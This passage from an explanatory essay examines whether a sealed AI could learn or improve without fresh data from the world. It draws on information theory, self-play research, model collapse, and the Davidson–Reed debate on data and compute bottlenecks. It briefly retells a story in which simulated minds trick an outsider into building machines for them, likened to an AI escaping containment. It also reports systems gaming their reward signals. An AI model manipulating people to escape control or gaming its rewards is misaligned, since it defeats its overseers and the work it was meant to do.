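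A random number generator illustrates the difference from Shannon's measure. A strong generator can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed, so in Shannon's theory the output contains at most 256 bits of information. An observer with realistic computing power cannot try them all. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, its output looks almost completely random to any such observer, with a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits. The epiplexity stays close to a small constant, so the computation has produced almost nothing for that observer to learn.

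The Game of Life, by contrast, produces structure. It is played on a grid whose cells turn on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules take a few lines to state, but they produce gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and many other kinds of object that collide and interact in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, because it can calculate every step, but one with limited time does better to learn what the objects are and how they behave. Finzi and colleagues argue that the time-limited observer can end up with a longer and more complex program than the one that generated the data.

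Their proofs leave open how much structure computation can create. They show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some datasets have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which they acknowledge is very modest. For larger amounts, they rely on estimates from training neural networks. In the simpler method, they plot a network's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. A network that keeps improving for a long time has presumably absorbed a lot of structure. They also warn that epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure would help with any particular task.

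None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality. An observer that studied the Game of Life for a thousand years might learn a lot about gliders, but it would learn nothing about the electrons in the computer running the game. Similarly, a sealed AI can gain more usable knowledge of whatever its own rules and data determine by computing more. Mahoney's limit of about 20 bits in a million generations therefore does not measure how much such an AI could learn.

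### Eight hypotheses and three bits

Suppose exactly one of eight compounds kills a bacterium, and an AI has no reason to favour any of them. The AI needs log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits to identify the right one, and a test that shows only whether the bacteria die provides at most one bit.

The obvious method is to test the compounds one at a time. The first test will probably fail, so it provides only about 0.54 bits on average, and the whole search takes about 4.4 tests on average and seven at worst. If mixing does not change what the compounds do, a better method is to test a mixture of four of the eight, which halves the possibilities whatever the result. Testing a mixture of two of the remaining four, and then one of the last two, identifies the right compound in exactly three tests. Intelligence can therefore reduce the average from 4.4 tests to three, but no method can average fewer.

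It can do so if somebody has already done the tests. Suppose that an old notebook contains these results:

| Compounds in the mixture | Bacteria |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | died |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | survived |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | died |

The first result leaves compounds 1 to 4, the second rules out 1 and 2, and the third rules out 4. The AI has therefore identified compound 3 as the answer without doing any laboratory work, even if the people who did the tests never noticed it.

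Now suppose that the third test had used compounds 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the bacteria survived. That test adds nothing to the first one, so compounds 3 and 4 both remain. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the odds between them:

P(3 | data) / P(4 | data) = [P(data | 3) / P(data | 4)] × [P(3) / P(4)]

Both hypotheses predict exactly the results in the notebook, so the fraction in the first brackets equals 1 and the odds stay even. No amount of further thought or computing power would change those odds, but one test of compound 3 by itself would show which hypothesis is right.

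Scientific problems are rarely this tidy. An instrument with many possible readings can provide several bits at once, investigators don't have a complete list of hypotheses, and rival theories seldom start out equally likely. If two theories predict the same data, a reasoner who follows Occam's razor, as AIXI does, will prefer the simpler one. But that preference comes from an assumption about the world rather than from the data. How much anyone can learn from very few observations therefore depends heavily on how reliable a guide simplicity is.

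### Physics from a falling apple

Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Over about a month and a half, the flickers spell out a binary message of 4,194,304 bits. After years of work, scientists' two leading theories are that the message is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and over the following decades the scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' world.

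The senders are simulating the humans' world on a computer, and they think far more slowly than the humans do. By the time the senders start teaching them the word "rock", the humans have been studying the senders for millennia. Eventually the humans trick somebody outside into mixing chemicals that arrived in the post, which gives them machines in the senders' world. An AI might be to us what these humans are to the senders.

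Yudkowsky concludes from the story that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". A single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

He accepts that finite data set a limit, since one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks people assume without good reason that the limit is close to what humans can manage. The bit counts partly support him. Three webcam frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits before compression, and in *Complexity and Intelligence* he guesses that the laws of physics might take 500 bits to describe.

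In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes the claim about the apple, while accepting that the first few frames would be very informative. From two pictures of a slightly turning apple, an AI might infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and from a third that they can accelerate. But later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed, so a large number of bits may contain little information. For example, in a dark room with the lens cap on, an excellent camera reveals hardly more than a terrible one.

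He also argues that the frames fit too many theories. The apple might fall because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because of some unseen property like electric charge. The theory that masses attract each other looks worse than these at first, because it requires an object off screen with about 10<sup>25</sup> times the mass of the apple. Two apples that fall side by side also do not visibly move toward each other. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times as hard.

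Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. His experiment illustrates titotal's general point that an observation is useful only if it isolates what one wants to know, which often takes equipment built for the purpose. At the end, titotal reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

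### Replies to titotal

Some of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal reads him as claiming that the AI would assign general relativity a decently high probability after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would have thought of the theory, perhaps not as its favourite. A system that worked through simple theories in order would eventually reach general relativity without observing anything, so on this reading the claim is easier to defend but less impressive. As titotal points out, a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations too. To use physics to build things, an AI would also have to know which equations are true.

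Readers who defended Yudkowsky argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind fluent in the relevant mathematics. Both theories predict nearly the same motion for an apple, so such a mind would have no reason to treat Newton's as the default. They also distinguished a theory that is simple to state from one that is easy to simulate. Opponents replied that general relativity looks natural to someone who already knows what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, whereas the imagined AI knows only what is in the frames.

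Other readers thought that titotal should have looked for evidence in the light rather than in the apple's fall. The light in a real photograph carries information about shadows, water droplets and the light source, and a superintelligence might work out relativity from how light behaves. But ordinary cameras record little of the fine detail in light that physicists used. Some also pointed out that a theory must explain the existence of the camera, the planet and the apples as well as gravity, and describing all that may take far more bits than the laws of physics do.

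Yudkowsky's story is more favourable to titotal than the claim about the apple is. After years of thought, a planet of geniuses still has two possible theories, and the second picture eliminates one of them. The third picture forces a major revision of their physics. Later they read the senders' research papers and learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders did, but they still rely on the senders having done those experiments.

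Even when the data do settle a question, finding the answer may take too much computing. *Challenge*, a puzzle inspired by the story, asks readers to find a short program that generates a certain file. The author's own program is about as short as the one behind an earlier puzzle, which readers had solved quickly, but it takes nearly ten minutes to run. Running a trillion such candidates in full would take one laptop about 19 million years. Intelligence helps because a good guesser would not have to try them all, but a short answer can still be hard to find.

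Real AI systems start with far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. They can read much of the scientific literature, including the results of experiments designed to separate one theory from another. General relativity shows both the uses and the limits of such records. By 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory can explain, by about 43 arcseconds a century in modern figures. In 1915 Einstein used decades-old observations to show that his new theory accounted for the difference. He also calculated that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as a calculation based on Newton's theory gives. No existing record could show which figure was right, so in 1919 astronomers travelled to Brazil and the island of Príncipe to photograph the stars around the Sun during an eclipse.

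## What systems have learned from their own games, simulations and proofs

Programs have learned a great deal from data they generated themselves. A chess program can test a move by playing on from it, without data from outside the computer, whereas astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to test Einstein's figure for how much the sun bends starlight. How much programs learn this way depends largely on what is used to check the results.

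### Games with known rules

Self-play is training in which a system learns from games or tasks it sets against itself, without human examples. The classic case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and trained separately on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It began each game with the rules and a neural network whose settings were random, and repeated these steps:

1. In each position, the network estimates who is likely to win and which moves look promising.
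2. A search uses the rules to follow the promising moves several turns ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and the final result.

The next search starts from better estimates and finds still better moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Its training included no games between people.

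The rules served as a perfect simulator, because they specify exactly which position follows each move, and as a perfect judge, because they specify who has won. Surgery has no equivalent of either, since a surgeon can't predict exactly what will follow each cut, and two colleagues may disagree about whether an operation went well.

Self-play can leave weaknesses even when a program trains on the exact rules of a game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Amateurs could beat this program, but it steered KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo had probably seen few such positions in training, because it mostly played against itself.

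### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks when a system can improve without any contact with the outside. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a closed system with no inputs or outputs. It contains an agent that learns. An observer outside assesses the agent's performance but cannot tell it the result. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

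- **Feedback:** the system contains a signal that is informative enough to learn from and stays aligned with what the observer cares about.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience keeps including the whole range of situations the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent has enough memory and compute.

AlphaZero easily meets the first condition, because an observer who wants good chess cares about winning, and the rules determine who won. KataGo's weakness came from positions that its self-play games hadn't covered adequately.

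Schaul mainly considers language systems whose outputs become their own inputs, a process he calls Socratic learning. He compares them to a circle of philosophers who deliberate undisturbed for millennia. He argues that such a system could far surpass its initial knowledge, but concedes that no current method of training language models gives it good enough feedback. Predicting the next word teaches a model only about text that already exists. People's ratings come from outside the system. A program trained to imitate those ratings can run inside it, but the system may then learn to produce answers that score well without being good.

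Schaul's remedy is to have the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and scoring. People can write a scoring rule for a particular negotiation, even though nobody knows how to write one for wisdom. A "meta-critic" inside the system would then judge which games were worth playing. This eases the feedback problem but doesn't remove it, and Schaul acknowledges that an agent that invents its own games lacks well-defined feedback on which ones to play.

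Schaul's claim about "any desired capability" also needs a restriction. By the data processing inequality, thinking adds no information about the outside world, so a capability that depends on facts missing from the system's initial data will never meet the coverage condition. His philosophers, for example, could not have worked out which moulds kill bacteria, though they might have discovered a great deal of mathematics.

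### Exercises that language models set themselves

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. The model writes its own programming exercises and learns from them by reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Each exercise involves a program, an input and the program's output. The model has to work out one of the three from the others, for instance by predicting the output or by writing a program that fits several examples. Its answers are checked by running the code in Python.

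The model earns a reward for each correct answer. It also earns a reward for each exercise it proposes, based on the fraction s of its own attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

An exercise that the system solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. Exercises that it always or never solves earn nothing, because it has nothing to learn from them yet.

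The main comparison used models with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A coding model of that size from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on average across coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although all the exercises were about programs.

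The "zero" in the title refers to the exercises, not to the models' earlier training on huge amounts of human text and code. Models that started out stronger gained more. Among the coding models, the gain rose from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a weaker model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from problems that people had selected. It is unclear from the scores how much of the improvement was new ability and how much was better use of what the models had already read.

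R-Zero, a similar system for mathematics, has no outside check on its answers. One copy of a model writes problems, another answers each problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran it for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy on test problems peaked in round 4, held roughly steady and then declined. If most of the answers share a mistake, nothing in R-Zero corrects it, and training makes it more likely.

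Wang and colleagues put the decline down to a lack of new material. After each round, they trained a small language model on the text that the system had just produced, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for the small model to predict:

C<sub>t</sub> = ℓ(D<sub>t</sub>) − ℓ(D<sub>t−1</sub>)

- D<sub>t</sub> is the text from round t, and D<sub>t−1</sub> is the text from the round before.
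- ℓ is the average difficulty of predicting a text, for the small model trained on D<sub>t−1</sub>.
- C<sub>t</sub> is the new content in round t. It is about zero if the round only repeats the previous one.

C<sub>t</sub> reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, so it gave some warning. But gibberish is also hard to predict, so a high C<sub>t</sub> doesn't guarantee that the new material is worth learning.

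Other researchers have seen similar declines. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) lists several systems that improved quickly and then became unstable because the part that sets the tasks drifted towards trivial or unsolvable ones. *R-Diverse* (2026) attributes such declines to problems that look different but exercise the same skill. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites a study that found a system collapses by default when it fails to filter its training data or tie its rewards to reality.

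Heylighen predicted that improvement would level off in isolation, and here it did, sometimes within a few rounds. The causes are more specific than isolation, though. Python and R-Zero's vote both run inside the computer, but Python's answer is right even when the model's is wrong.

### Training on a model's own output

A language model can also deteriorate if it trains on text that another model wrote, without any exercises or rewards. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

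Rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 sentences then has a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1,000</sup>) of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the phrase won't produce it, so later generations can't recover it.

This result depends on throwing the original data away, though it is often cited as proof that AI cannot learn from synthetic data, meaning data that programs generate. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data in each generation and adding the new data to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, but if the data accumulate, the error never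 exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. The language models that Gerstgrasser's team trained on accumulated data did not collapse either.

Shumailov's models also trained on whatever their predecessors wrote, good or bad. Suppose instead that a model solves a fifth of its problems and a reliable checker discards the wrong solutions. The next model then trains only on correct solutions, which are better than the first model's average output. The checker identifies which answers are right, which the first model had no way to do by itself.

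### Starting without human data

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further than Zhao and colleagues by starting from random networks untrained on any text. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to Chalmers's leakproof world, where the keepers tell the mind inside as little as possible. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time.

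The researchers gave the generator more reward when the change that a new output would make to the learner's settings matched the way those settings had changed over the second half of training so far. This favours programs that build on something the learner has already been able to learn. Rewarding the generator only for outputs that were hard to predict would not have worked, because it could have earned that reward with random bytes, from which the learner would learn nothing.

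The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more compute for self-play, and much faster than when they drew the programs at random. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, whereas random drawing would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also learn simple tasks from examples, such as reversing a string or adding numbers.

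To explain how a system can improve at predicting data it has never seen, Cowsik and colleagues propose this formula for its prediction error:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sub>c</sub><sup>β</sup> + C/D<sub>u</sub><sup>γ</sup>

- L is the prediction error, and E is the part that nothing can remove.
- N is the size of the model.
- D<sub>c</sub> is the amount of contingent information it has received, such as the facts and vocabulary of a particular world.
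- D<sub>u</sub> is the amount of universal structure it has met, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which turns up in many kinds of data.
- A, B, C, α, β and γ are constants.

A sealed system can increase D<sub>u</sub> by generating more programs but cannot increase D<sub>c</sub>. Its error therefore falls towards a higher limit than the error of a system with access to the world. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and write that facts about a particular world must come from interaction with it.

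The formula is an interpretation of their results, which come from small models with fewer than 25 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than the Qwen model above. The researchers also used some English text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not for the training itself. The models got better at predicting the next byte of English, which is far short of understanding a sentence. Still, the experiment shows that a program can learn something useful about our world's data without being trained on any.

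### Simulators that a program learns

For most tasks nobody can write down the rules, but a program may be able to learn a simulator, called a world model, from recordings. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap built one for the video game Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to look for diamonds without playing the real game during training. The task takes a player thousands of mouse and keyboard actions.

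Dreamer 4 learned from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. It first learned to predict what the screen would show after each action, and then practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. In the real game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. Earlier agents that learned only from recordings had never found any.

The agent practised without new observations, but its simulator was learned from recordings of human play. A learned simulator can be wrong about anything the recordings do not show. If nobody in them ever mixed two substances, the world model has to predict the result without an example, and an agent that practises in it may learn to rely on that prediction. AlphaZero did not have this problem, because the rules of chess are correct for every position, including those nobody has reached.

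### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example of a subject a closed system could pursue, because a program can check a proof without observing the world. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. In Schaul's main example, a closed system contains Lean, a list of unproved statements and an agent that earns a point for each new proof. The agent proves lemmas, reuses them in harder proofs, and might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty of feedback.

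However, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that a perfect judge does not solve the problem of coverage. They had a 7-billion-parameter model try to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. A copy of the model, called the Conjecturer, wrote easier practice theorems related to those the model had not yet proved. At first, the Conjecturer was rewarded only for writing practice theorems of suitable difficulty. It learned to produce long, contrived statements, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "this or that". They were valid exercises, but practising on them did not help the model prove the original theorems.

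Heylighen expected this kind of trouble from a reasoner without values. Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, the system kept improving for 200 rounds. By then, it had proved more of the theorems than a model almost a hundred times larger could prove in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. The researchers projected that the system would eventually prove 7% more of the theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning.

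The Guide supplied the values that Heylighen thought a sealed program would lack, but those values came from people. The base model had learned from human mathematics. The researchers also read many of the generated theorems, noted their flaws and revised the Guide's instructions.

The strongest AI systems have recently made rapid progress in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and consists of research-level problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores come from different versions, because Epoch had corrected the benchmark and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so answer keys written by people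 can be unreliable even in mathematics. But errors in the old version cannot explain most of the rise in scores.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web, many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Bailey and colleagues had to remove theorems from their collection because a faulty translation into Lean had made them impossible to prove.

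All of these systems learned from human mathematics, so none was sealed off from outside data. But Tier 4 problems require no new observations, and scores on them rose from almost nothing to near the maximum in 14 months. The claim that a program can hardly improve without fresh data from the world is therefore wrong about mathematics. Whether it is right about other kinds of work is disputed, and the dispute became prominent in 2026.

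### Work that no program can grade

Some of the strongest advocates of self-play agree that a sealed computer is not enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI cannot go far beyond people by imitating human data. A system that had learned to reason from people of 300 years ago might have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and it would have had to test its ideas against the world to get further. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. This is close to Heylighen's loop of acting, sensing and correcting.

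Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the case against a closed explosion most fully. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, a research organisation concerned with AI policy, argues as follows:

1. Systems become good at what they practise.
2. For most jobs, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people take to do the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.
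3. Better learning algorithms do not help if the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulations cannot supply the data, because a program that does not understand a task cannot tell whether it is improving. Some facts, such as what customers will buy, do not even exist until the customers choose.
5. So AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the economy, which will be slow.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving at its own tests without getting better at anything else. He points out that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

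His fourth step is the strongest, and R-Zero's decline is a small example of it. The third step is weaker, because there are usually some relevant data. Reed describes spending weeks preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play, and seeing his plans fail within minutes. This shows that preparation is a poor substitute for practice. But he would presumably play better after five games, and a quicker learner might need only two. So it matters how much practice a very good learner would need, and we can't tell that from this example.

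In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasted Reed's view with that of Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought. Reed imagined every employee of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thought it would take months to collect enough data, that the first attempts to use them would fail, and that such delays could add up to several years. Transformer also quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI companies, as saying that a shortage of human experts holds this work back and that rushing it produces "slop". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which took a few hours, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because a car that learns by trial and error on real roads has to do so slowly and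 safely.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson set out the opposite case in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It concerns a software intelligence explosion, one driven only by better algorithms, with the stock of computer hardware held fixed. The argument has five steps:

1. Today's AI needs far more examples than a person does, so teaching it every job by present methods could take decades.
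2. AI will first automate AI research, where its developers can observe the work directly and test whether a change helped.
3. The automated researchers will find a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as people do, or fewer. People show that such an algorithm is possible.
4. The algorithm will work in other fields, because learning algorithms transfer well even when the networks they train do not. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method can learn either game.
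5. AI will then learn most jobs from a modest amount of real data. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, that would give it more than 300 years of experience.

Davidson expects AI to develop a learning algorithm mainly on digital tasks, check it on a few real ones, and then collect data from the rest of the economy to learn other jobs. He and Reed disagree largely about how long this last stage will take. Davidson guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. He recognises that companies may refuse to share their records, but expects AI developers to pay them well or train a separate system for each company.

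The second step answers part of Reed's objection. AI research is a real task that takes place in the data centre, so the researchers there have direct access to it. They can train a new model and see whether it predicts text better or solves more problems. They still need tests that measure the right thing, and Reed's point about SWE-bench applies to those tests.

Davidson gives three examples for the fourth step. AlphaZero's method transferred between games that all had a perfect simulator and a perfect judge, so its success is weak evidence about work that has neither. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a better example, because engineers developed it for text and it also works for images, sound and robots. But it needed large amounts of new data in each field, so it shows that a design can transfer, but not that it will learn quickly in a new field.

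The third example is the human brain, which evolved among hunters and can now learn string theory. Davidson finds this striking because brains were not selected for modern work, whereas AI companies can deliberately test for transfer. However, natural selection shaped brains in the physical world for hundreds of millions of years, so they are not an example of a learning algorithm developed in a sealed computer. Transformer's example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours has the same problem, because she has already spent about 16 years watching things move and steering her own body around them.

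In a separate part of his essay, Davidson expects two data shortages during the explosion itself. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it can no longer use their work as a model and will have to create better examples itself. When AI invents a new technique, it will lack the millions of human posts and programs from which it learned the old ones. Davidson accepts that both shortages will slow progress, but he argues that they slow each step by about the same factor and so cannot prevent acceleration. The first two rows of the table are his example, from a footnote in the Forethought newsletter's copy. The other two rows show what happens if the delay grows.

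| Effect of data shortages | From human level to somewhat superhuman | From there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| Both steps take 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| The first takes 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| The first takes 1.5 times as long, the second 6 times | 6 months | 6 months |

In his example, progress stops accelerating only if the delay factor quadruples between the steps. That would be a very large change, so the argument is strong if the explosion would otherwise be fast. It is weaker if progress would otherwise accelerate only slightly. If the steps would take 4 and 3.5 months, for example, a delay factor that rises from 1.5 to 1.8 lengthens them to 6 and 6.3 months, and progress slows down.

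The factor might grow because each generation's work is harder to judge than the last. Davidson replies that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. This is true of proofs and most programs, but less clearly true of deciding which line of research to pursue for the next three years. He also considers whether data may already have been getting harder to improve as they approach the level of the best experts. In that case, past progress already includes the slowdown, and progress could accelerate more once AI has passed that level.

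There is little public evidence about which of these is happening. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, notes that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions, and discusses the case for publishing them.

Davidson's final step has a gap that a better learning algorithm would not close. A thousand recordings of four months each add up to more than 300 years of work, but none shows the result of a decision that takes five years to have its effect. This hardly matters for a call centre, since most calls end within minutes. But to learn which factories were worth building, an AI would need older records that link decisions to their results, and where nobody kept such records, it would have to wait for new results.

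## Whether compute for experiments limits AI research

Davidson expects AI to automate AI research first, partly because automated researchers can test their ideas inside the data centre. But every test uses some of its computing power. A sceptic can accept that AI research needs no body or laboratory and still argue that it will slow down if the amount of hardware stays fixed.

A neural network's code, its training data and the random numbers it starts with determine how well it performs after training. Its performance is a logical question, as Cole's factors were, because nothing outside the computer affects the answer. But nobody knows a general way to find the answer faster than training the network and testing it. To test a new training method, researchers therefore train one model with it and one without it, and compare them. They usually start with small models because these need less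 compute, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

These trials use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the other 90% went to training that did not directly affect a public product.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for 1,000 experiments a week. If it replaces them with a million equally good AI researchers and buys no more hardware, each AI can run one experiment every 19 years. In practice, each would wait even longer, because running the AIs would use some of the compute available for experiments.

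An advocate of the software intelligence explosion can reply that a million researchers would make much better use of the same 1,000 experiments. The sceptic accepts this but points out that ideas get harder to find. Each new one takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows once the researchers are using their compute as well as anyone could.

### How a fixed input caps the pace

Economists have a standard formula for production from two inputs that can partly replace each other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research:

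R = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

- R is the pace of progress in AI software.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labour, human or artificial.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute relative to labour.
- ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures the same thing, is 1/(1 − ρ).

Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1, which means that ρ is negative, and substitutes if it is above 1. A taxi firm's cars and drivers are complements, because a hundred drivers with one car can't carry many more passengers than two or three could.

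Let K and L both start at 1, so that R is also 1, and let α be 0.5. If K stays fixed while L grows without limit and ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero (for ρ = −1, it is 1/L) and R approaches 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>. For ρ = −0.4 this limit is about 5.7, so no number of AI researchers could make progress more than about 5.7 times as fast as at the start. The table gives the pace for other values.

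| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | No cap |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 25,000 | No cap |

The value of −0.4 comes from an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch AI used this estimate in the argument Davidson quotes, and concluded that complementarity this strong would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell how Epoch AI had arrived at the tenfold figure. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and 100.

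The cap limits the pace of progress, not how intelligent AI can become. At 5.7 times the present pace, ten years of progress would take 21 months. But the pace would not stay that high, because ideas get harder to find and nothing compensates for this once extra labour has almost no effect.

The cap also depends heavily on α, which Davidson treats as less important than ρ. At the starting point, α equals compute's share of research spending if the company divides its money efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, the cap would be 2.8 instead of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4, and 7.6 instead of 32 for ρ = −0.2.

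### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity for AI research itself, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, the laboratories should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. The elasticity σ is the slope in this equation:

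ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, σ, was 2.58. When the average wage rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, the laboratories used about 2.6% more compute per employee. At that elasticity, compute and labour are substitutes, so limited compute does not cap the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments that a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models:

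E = xK/T

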